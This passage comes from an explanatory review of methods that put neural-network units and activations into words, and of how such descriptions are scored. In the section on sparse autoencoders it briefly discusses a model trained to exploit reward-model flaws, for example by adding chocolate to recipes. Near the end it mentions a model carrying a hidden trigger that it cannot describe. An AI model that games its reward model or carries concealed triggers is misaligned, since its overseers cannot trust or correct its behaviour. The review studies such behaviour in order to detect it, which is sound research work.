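| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

The passages do contain "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". Probably no one would put "the letters ab" on a concept list, so this is a success for free description.

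The chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. Part of this lead may come from selection, since the method keeps whichever candidate works best with a simulator, and the people had no simulator to help them choose. Describing each neuron cost about 4.6 cents, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

### What each test can miss

Simulation can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops labelling software, gives the example of a unit that activates on the word "stop" only in certain contexts. If the description just says "the word 'stop'", the simulator marks every "stop" as active and can still reach a high correlation. The test therefore favours recall over precision. Feldhus and Kopf add that the simulator is itself a model nobody fully understands, so a high score may reflect its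 skill at guessing patterns more than the quality of the description.

A test called detection takes less compute because it skips the token-by-token predictions. A judge model reads the description and a set of passages, then decides whether each passage activates the unit. In a related test called fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the unit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a typical example of detection. For each of 100 neurons, the judge sorted ten passages that activate the neuron and ten that don't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

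In the third kind of test, such as CoSy, a generator produces new inputs from the description and the researcher checks whether they activate the unit. When Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on the output units of a ResNet-18, the correct labels scored 0.98 and random ones 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. Generated pictures activated these units about as strongly as photographs did, so the score doesn't seem to depend on oddities of the generator.

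Detection and generation catch different errors. Suppose a neuron activates on passages about reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, and on nothing else. One passage in 10,000 is about reinforcement learning and one in 500 is about machine learning of any kind. "Q-learning", a particular algorithm, fits a tenth of the passages that activate the neuron. If half the passages in the detection test activate the neuron and the rest are random, a perfect judge and a generator that writes typical passages would give these results:

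| Description | Detection accuracy | Generated passages that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| machine learning | 99.9% | 5% |
| reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% |
| Q-learning | 55% | 100% |

The description "machine learning" is wrong for 19 of every 20 passages it covers, but this barely lowers the detection score, because random text is almost never about machine learning. Random text makes an easy comparison because the judge only has to tell passages on roughly the right subject from passages on everything else. If the silent passages were about other kinds of machine learning, accuracy with the same description would fall to 50%.

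Tests that use generated inputs also need difficult comparisons. Hoang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to golden retrievers but is labelled "pembroke", a breed of corgi. Pictures of pembrokes probably activate it more than pictures of animals that aren't dogs, so the wrong label would score well in that comparison. In their test, a language model lists close relatives of the labelled concept, such as other breeds of dog, and an image generator produces pictures of the concept and its relatives. The score is the probability that a picture of the labelled concept activates the neuron more than a picture of a relative does. If the relatives include golden retrievers, "pembroke" should fail. However, the test is only as strict as the list of relatives, which a person or a model also has to propose.

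A unit with several triggers can also get a high-scoring description. *DUNE* (2026) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93. If most of the activating passages in such a test are of one kind, describing only that kind is enough for a high score.

### Agents that run their own experiments

In the methods described so far, the explainer reads a fixed set of examples. To find out whether a neuron responds to machine learning in general, a person would write a few sentences about other algorithms and check the neuron's response. Language models can now do this as agents that choose an experiment, run it and use the result to plan the next one.

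In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that neurons are easier to understand than most of the field has assumed. They had agents describe neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open-weight language model, and tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge given only the description was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. Random text is easy to rule out, so a description that was much too broad could have done as well. Like human raters' errors, the judge's 5% error rate matters more if the neuron is seldom active. For a neuron that activates on one passage in 100, the judge could raise about five false alarms for every activation it catches.

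The simulation test is more demanding. Removing a neuron makes the language model worse at predicting text. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations, token by token, with ones simulated from its description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Unlike a correlation, this measures whether the description correctly predicts the activations that matter to the model's output. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums did far worse on a related measure, but they covered the whole range of activations, while the 73% applies only to strong ones. Tigges and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations with evidence that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active.

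For the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new passages, and these activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would be of little help here, so the result is good evidence that each description contains a real trigger of its neuron. However, a neuron with two triggers would pass the test even if its description mentioned only one.

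Four days after Goodfire published these results, testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where people need it most. The post suggests testing on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

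It isn't clear how much the experiments improve the descriptions. *automating interpretability with agents 2* compares Delphi, EleutherAI's software, which writes a description after one look at the examples, with an agent that can test hypotheses and alter the model's activations. The agent matched Delphi's scores, and human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. The experiments may add little, or the scores may not measure what they add. The post also found that some of Delphi's descriptions were factually wrong and others were correct but unreadable, and a score based on easy comparisons may not rise when an agent fixes either problem.

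*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment to reject labels for neurons in image networks. Its method, SIEVE, first sets aside neurons whose strongest activations hardly stand out from their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, it takes the 20 images with the highest activations, crops them to the active region, groups similar crops, and proposes two concepts per group. An image generator then draws each concept, and SIEVE measures how often the pictures strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, pictures of "curly dense coat" did so 98% of the time and pictures of "small round beards" only 26%, although both concepts had looked plausible from the top images.

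This causally tests what activates the unit, but not whether the network uses the concept. On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels activated their neurons 86% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Some of that lead is expected, because SIEVE uses the same measure to reject bad labels. On the output units, SIEVE's labels were hardly closer in meaning to the true class names than CLIP-Dissect's (0.455 and 0.454 on the same similarity scale). SIEVE also takes its concepts from a fixed list, so if the right one is missing, the check can reject the wrong labels but cannot supply the right one.

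### Several descriptions for one unit

A single description suits a unit that responds to one kind of input. If the top examples are of several kinds, the explainer may describe only the most common kind, or give a description vague enough to cover them all.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives each unit five descriptions, on the assumption that the passages that activate it most strongly can be a mixture. PRISM takes 1,000 passages spread over the top 1% of a unit's activations, which covers more variety than the top ten or twenty passages would. It turns each passage into a vector that represents its meaning and sorts the vectors into five groups. The explainer then reads the 20 most strongly activating passages from each group and describes what they share. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes the same assumption and uses several agents to find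 and describe the parts of the mixture.

To test PRISM, the researchers adapted CoSy to text, with a language model writing ten passages for each description. As in the image version, a score of 0.5 is chance. The table compares PRISM with the best method that gives one description per unit.

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Best single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
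| Llama-3.1-8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The first column of scores makes PRISM look better than it is, because it reports the highest of five scores, which will be fairly high even if the descriptions are poor. In CoSy's image tests, the scores of random labels had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If scores varied as much here, the best of five irrelevant descriptions would average about 0.73. The GPT-2 XL result is well above that, and even the average description for that model does as well as the best rival. For the Llama neurons, the average is barely better than chance. But scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced the descriptions with random ones, so the descriptions carry some information about their units.

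PRISM also produces five descriptions for every unit, however many triggers it has. With more groups, the best description improved but the average got worse, because the method began to split passages that belonged together. A labeller can compare the five descriptions and treat very similar ones as a single concept. But passages that differ in subject can still share the property that activates the unit, as the neuron for "ab" shows. PRISM sorts passages by meaning, so it would probably put that neuron's shareholder notice and bug report in different groups, and the explainer would be less likely to identify what they have in common.

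### Good scores for untrained networks

A description can be accurate without showing that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers, which left them unable to predict text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the random models, had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

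In the larger models, trained and random networks had nearly the same scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier Anthropic result in which scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The likely explanation is that random layers preserve information about the input tokens. A language model first turns each token into a vector, and it uses the same vector every time the token appears. Random layers scramble this vector but don't erase it, so an autoencoder can still find a latent that activates on, say, the word "file". The description "the word 'file'" is then correct and easy to apply. In a control that supports this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance.

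They also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers activated on more kinds of token, as one would expect if they stand for more abstract things. In the random models, latents in every layer activated on only one or a few tokens. So the autoencoders did find something different in the trained models, but the average description score didn't show the difference.

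Some researchers took the first version of the study as a serious blow to sparse autoencoders. Others disagreed in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter pointed out that the three latents the study displayed from a random network all responded to single tokens, which makes them the easiest kind to describe. The commenter added that Anthropic's researchers had tried random weights in 2023 and found only two kinds of latent: some responded to single tokens, and the others seemed to respond to arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts. The researchers couldn't make sense of the second kind. Another commenter blamed the scoring methods rather than the autoencoders. A third was unsurprised, reasoning that autoencoders may learn the structure of the data more than the structure of the model.

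Heap and colleagues largely agree with the first two replies. They accept that autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones, but argue that a high average score doesn't prove it. For a labeller, this means comparing the scores with those from a random network and checking whether a latent responds to more than one token before reading much into its description.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made the autoencoder partly random instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent activates, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. The researchers froze one of these at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a little from their random starting points. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions of latents from these partly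 random autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

This result is harder to dismiss as an effect of using an untrained network, since this language model works. It suggests that many ways of dividing up a layer's activations produce units with good descriptions, and that the network needn't use any particular one of them. The description scores come from a single training run, so the gap of 0.03 might be somewhat larger or smaller in another.

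### How open the vocabulary really is

In principle, a language model can propose anything that people can put into words, but in practice it is first limited by the examples it reads. It can't name a trigger that doesn't appear in them. Choi and colleagues concede that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on activations below the top range, which their descriptions may not cover. The description also depends on the collection of texts, just as a scene classifier's labels changed from one half of Broden to the other.

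The examples also show only what activates a unit, not what the unit does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) discusses a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards answering "John", whether the answer refers to the author of the fourth Gospel or to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Transluce's description of this neuron doesn't mention John. The explainer could have used any English word, but its description was based on the texts that come before the answer, where "John" need not appear.

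The explainer's tendencies narrow the choice further. Hoang and colleagues used GPT-4V, a model that reads images, and got answers such as "a variety of objects in different settings". They got fewer of these by adding examples of bad answers to the instructions. GPT-4V also tended to refuse when the images had no obvious common concept, so Hoang and colleagues first removed the images that were least like the rest. This makes a clear answer more likely, but it can remove images that would have shown the answer was incomplete. Feldhus and Kopf note that descriptions also change with the wording of the instructions and the choice of explainer.

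Selection by score also discards correct descriptions that the simulator can't apply, because they get low scores. In work by Choi and colleagues, some neurons responded to the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, and the simulator at first couldn't score descriptions that mentioned these markers. They fixed this by adding new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary, which they could do because they knew what was missing. They then trained a new explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions, which presumably makes it better at writing descriptions that the simulator can use. If both models lacked a concept, the only sign would be a low score.

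A useful description has to be short. Free description can easily supply an ordinary concept missing from a list, and "checkerboard patterns" would be an obvious proposal for the checkerboard unit. It can also cover some features that have no name, since the explainer can write a sentence where no single word exists. But if a property takes a page to explain, the description is too long to be useful. Choi and colleagues suggest that descriptions could also be computer programs, which could express exact rules that are awkward to put into prose, although people would still have to understand the program.

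A unit may have a simple explanation even when the explainer's description of it is vague. For example, four of the five descriptions of the neuron for "ab" scored below 0.3, and a labeller who had stopped after those four would probably have dismissed the neuron as responding to a jumble of technical terms.

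## Putting a whole activation into words

The methods described so far label one unit at a time. Researchers can also start with the whole vector that a layer computes at one token and measure how much of it words can account for. The remainder is a natural place to look for missing concepts. For several reasons, however, its size does not measure the share of a model's internal state that lies outside human concepts.

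In a language model, this vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for each token that could come next.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the model's own tokens as the vocabulary. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the vector at a middle layer by W_U straight away, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This shortcut, the logit lens, works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, because the layers in between change how the vector encodes information. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces those layers with an estimate of their average effect:

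J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The derivative is a matrix describing how a small change to this vector would alter the final vector at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 pieces of text to capture the general effect of a change, not just its effect in one context. "Norm" is the model's own rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

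For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the model's middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the method, applies the lens to Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, and finds "spiders" at the top of the list in three middle layers for a similar prompt.

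### A tenth of the variance

Each token has its own J-lens vector, so there are more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. With no limit on how many to combine, they could probably rebuild any activation, and the vocabulary would seem to capture everything. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few vectors with non-negative weights:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

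The J-space is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce, with k usually no more than 25. This limit comes from the middle layers, where each added J-lens vector, up to about the 25th, improves the reconstruction more than adding a random direction does.

The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the activations these sums explained. In the middle layers, the sums never explained more than 10% beyond what the same number of random directions did. The researchers also built vectors for single concepts by recording the activation after a request such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average for other concepts. The J-space part of these vectors accounted for a median of only 6–7% of their variance.

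This small part has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, the model was told to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped in a different item using either the J-space part of its vector or the rest, scaled to the same size. The new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part, compared with 5% with the rest.

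To test what Sonnet 4.5 can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was about to produce, so that the test would not simply block its answer. Even with the widest range of layers, the model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Because the test removes ten vectors at each position and not the whole J-space, the surviving abilities may still use some of what is left.

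### Ordinary concepts outside the J-space

Much of what lies outside the J-space is ordinary information, and part of it can be a second copy of something the vocabulary already covers. After the model had read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer about a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish, so it must also represent the language of the text in a form that the swap did not reach.

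Line length is an even clearer case. Given text with lines of a fixed width, the model starts new lines in about the right place, so it must keep track of how long the current line is. Yet the lens shows no numbers while it does this. If the prompt asks for the length of a line, numbers appear in the lens at twenty positions and the model answers "46". Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changes the answer to "65" but has no effect on where the model breaks lines. Anyone can understand the number of characters in a line, but the model doesn't keep it in the form of a word unless it needs to report it or reason about it.

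Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They counted a latent as part of the J-space if its direction pointed to a small number of tokens. Leaving out latents that merely trigger the next token, at most about 15% qualified in any layer. Three of the latents outside it respond to

- the loop variable in a loop that counts down
- the first digit of a page range in an academic citation
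- section headings in academic papers written in Markdown, a simple formatting language.

The researchers' own labels describe these latents well, even though the researchers say that latents of this kind encode "no nameable concept". The latents lack only a single token that names them. But three chosen examples can't show that the other latents outside the J-space are just as easy to describe.

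Even common words can be missing from a vocabulary of single tokens. "Blackmail" appears in the lens only as "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built replacement vectors for about 12,700 common words, using texts that each word would naturally complete. With these vectors, they could read both concepts directly.

At some positions, the lens's top tokens make no sense to the researchers. These readings could be noise, concepts with no single-token name, or something meaningful that they fail to recognise. The researchers have not counted how often such readings occur, and the lens gives them no way to tell unnamed or alien features from noise.

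### From activation to text and back

Explanations in whole sentences should capture more. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from this text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

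Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation h̄. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

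An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation as input, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text and describes what a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same text. This raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

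The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the text in ordinary English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

To test whether the words relate to what the model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model normally rhymes this with "rabbit". The text for the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second.

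The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some resulting lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

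Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

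Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this links the activation to the choice, but not that it reveals a belief. They suggest that adding the vector may simply have the same effect as telling the model in its prompt that even numbers are penalised. This objection matters less to someone who only wants to know which concept an activation contains, because the edit still shows that "reward" and "penalty" have roughly their usual meanings in these texts.

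### Useful text with false details

Many of the details in the texts are false. According to one text, a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers advise readers to look for themes and to distrust single details.

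In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One language model used only an autoencoder's text to answer questions about the original passage and to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates. Another checked each statement in the text against the passage.

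| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Statements unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The texts clearly carry information about the passage, even though it doesn't support most of their statements. One passage gave the real name of a performer, Jonn Hart, as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The corresponding text contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. All three are wrong, but a reader could still work out that the passage reveals someone's real name, and perhaps that the name ends in something like "-ell".

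Lek and colleagues checked statements only against the passage, so the last column doesn't measure how often the texts misdescribe the activation. For example, "the next line will end with *rabbit*" would count as unsupported because the passage so far contains no rabbit, even though it would correctly describe the model's plan. Invented names are harder to explain as correct descriptions of the activation.

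### How the training set-up shapes the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that an index combining unsupported statements with faults in the writing rose with the FVE, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.96. This shows that the FVE can improve while the text becomes less reliable. It doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more false statements, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

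The descriptions used in the warm start also matter. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders with different warm starts reconstructed activations with similar accuracy but produced statements that differed in plausibility. If the same activation can be reconstructed from two quite different texts, we can't tell from the FVE which one describes it.

Lek and colleagues also changed the reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the text to remove random noise from an activation instead of guessing the activation from scratch. On the same three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information, with a smaller rise in unsupported statements and fewer writing faults. The number of false statements therefore depends at least partly on the reward, not only on what the activation contains.

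### Why a high FVE doesn't make the words true

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text describes it. Suppose the verbalizer writes "dog" whenever the activation is about cats, and "cat" whenever it is about dogs. The reconstructor trains with the verbalizer, so it can learn this code, and the FVE will then be as high as if the words were right.

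Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled the paragraphs and translated everything into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This makes it unlikely that much information is hidden in the texts' exact wording or order. But the cat-and-dog code would pass these tests, because "chien" could stand for a cat as easily as "dog" does. Editing the text is a better test, because under the swapped code, changing "dog" to "cat" would push the model towards dogs. In the couplet experiment, writing "mouse" produced mice, so at least those words had roughly their ordinary meanings.

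Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true statement harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify the false statements in any one text. Deleting false statements related to the passage also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, so some false statements help the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses single claims and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. It reports a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

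The reconstructor can also add information of its own. It is a language model, so if the text says "a legal contract", it can fill in the formal style and long sentences that usually go with one. The FVE then includes features the text never mentions.

The score can be too low as well. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The statement "it is horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right cancel out when averaged, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, and the statement earns no reward. In general, for activations and guesses of length 1, the smallest possible expected error is

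2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to the text z. A true statement that leaves this average unchanged doesn't raise the best possible FVE. Some of the unexplained variance may therefore concern things that the text already says.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary also leaves part of each activation unexplained. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear formula applied to the original activation could predict about half of this error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

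The half of the error that a simple formula can predict is not random noise. It may include features the dictionary has no entry for yet, and a larger dictionary could add some of these. Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in the other half, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. Some of that half may come from errors the autoencoder introduces rather than from the model. It still matters, because it accounted for its proportional share of the damage when they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions.

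The dictionary can lack a concept that people could easily put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. For instance, the model had learned to put chocolate in recipes because its training documents said that reward models prefer this. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had latents for individual habits such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connects them. A natural language autoencoder, also trained on general text, did name this idea, sometimes along with the invented study from which the model had learned it. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the model, so it had already been trained on the same documents. The sparse autoencoder probably lacked the concept because its own training texts seldom involved it.

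A small remainder would not show that people understand the rest, either. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards a sparse autoencoder only for accurate reconstruction, not for a dictionary that people can interpret. So an autoencoder could explain 90% of the variance using latents that nobody can label.

### What unexplained variance means

The share of an activation that words capture depends heavily on how the researchers measure it. Gurnee and colleagues also built an "oracle lens", in which a language model proposes short phrases and a second model turns each phrase into a vector. A weighted sum of these vectors approximates the activation.

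| Vocabulary | How the activation is rebuilt | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 single tokens (J-lens) | Weighted sum of fixed vectors | At most 10% more than random directions |
| A list of short phrases (oracle lens) | Weighted sum of vectors, one per phrase | 31% |
| Several short paragraphs (natural language autoencoder) | A trained language model | 60–80% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different models and layers, and the 31% is for activations rescaled so that every direction counts about equally. But all three vocabularies consist of ordinary words, so the 90% left over in the first row can't be a measure of what human language is unable to express. Even the 20–40% left over in the last row may partly reflect the text's length limit (under 500 tokens) or an imperfect reconstructor.

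Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. The first has a variance of 9 but no effect on later layers. The second has a variance of only 1 but determines whether the model answers yes or no. A vocabulary that covers only the second part explains everything about the answer but only 10% of the variance. The other 90% comes from the part that has no effect. *J-Space* adds that a tenth of the variance is not a tenth of the dimensions or of the information.

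Some of the remainder may be noise that affects nothing and so contains no concept to find. To show that part of it matters, researchers have to change that part and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A part that matters may still represent something as ordinary as the length of a line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot put it into words. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger, an input that sets off unusual behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, although researchers can detect it by other means. But the trigger could be a simple phrase that anyone would understand, so a concept that a model can't put into words may still be familiar to people.

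## Telling a mixture of concepts from a single concept

When no listed concept fits a unit, the unit may be responding to a mixture of concepts or to a single concept that the labeller hasn't recognised. The labeller has to split a mixture into its parts, whereas identifying a single concept means finding what the inputs that activate the unit have in common. For years, most interpretability researchers treated the neurons of language models as mixtures, but in the autumn of 2026 several groups argued that most of these neurons are not mixtures.

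### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. On the superposition account, cats and cars can share a neuron because they seldom appear together, and later layers can use other neurons, such as one that responds to fur, to distinguish them. If so, the pairing is arbitrary, since cats could just as easily have shared a neuron with bridges, and finding one trigger doesn't help the labeller find the next.

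A neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars may stand for a single concept, since both have two round shapes side by side above a horizontal one. The labeller can test this with other images that share the arrangement, such as an owl's face or a drawing of two circles above a line. If the neuron stays inactive, a mixture becomes more likely, though the labeller may have guessed the wrong common property.

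*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It is hard to think of a single concept that covers all four.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a unit

If a neuron is a mixture, its own activation doesn't show which trigger is present, but the rest of the layer might. A sparse autoencoder therefore works on the whole activation vector h. Its encoder computes one number fᵢ for each latent, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions dᵢ in those amounts:

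fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions and the constants to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets its strength. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by using longer directions and smaller latents.

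Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A activates on both cats and cars, and neuron B only on cats, so a cat gives the vector (1, 1) and a car gives (1, 0). A dictionary with one direction per neuron can rebuild both vectors, with a penalty of 2 for the cat and 1 for the car. A dictionary with one direction for cats and one for cars also rebuilds both, but lowers the cat's penalty to √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, which separates cats from cars. Its car latent activates when A is active and B is not.

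Anthropic's researchers applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 latents, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater scored neurons and latents for interpretability from 0 to 14. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Because of this result, many researchers switched from labelling neurons to labelling latents.

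Splitting a unit this way doesn't prove that it was a mixture, because splitting a single concept can also lower the penalty. Suppose all cats share one direction, with strength 1, and tabbies and Siamese cats each differ from it by 0.2 in opposite directions. With a "cat" latent and a latent for the difference, the penalty is 1.2 per cat. With a separate latent for each breed, it is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02. If the autoencoder has enough latents, it will drop "cat" and learn the breeds.

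Anthropic's researchers saw something like this with base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A small dictionary had one latent for it, and a larger dictionary had three. Two of the three seemed to separate letters from digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to a single concept they had not thought of, base64 that encoded ordinary text.

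### Which splits belong to the model

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for signs that learned splits reflect the model. They studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained a transcoder with about 256,000 latents twice, from different random starting points. Only about 20,400 latents from one run had a close match in the other, and roughly 12,600 of those were near-copies of single neurons. These near-copies accounted for almost all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer on how small changes in the input affect the output.

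Many of the splits that reappear therefore just reproduce the neurons. The others may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each, picked the latent and the neuron that best indicated it. The latent activated most strongly on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron did so in almost none. They are unsure whether the model represents such phrases separately or the transcoder has merely found a convenient way to divide up the text.

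### The argument that most neurons have one main job

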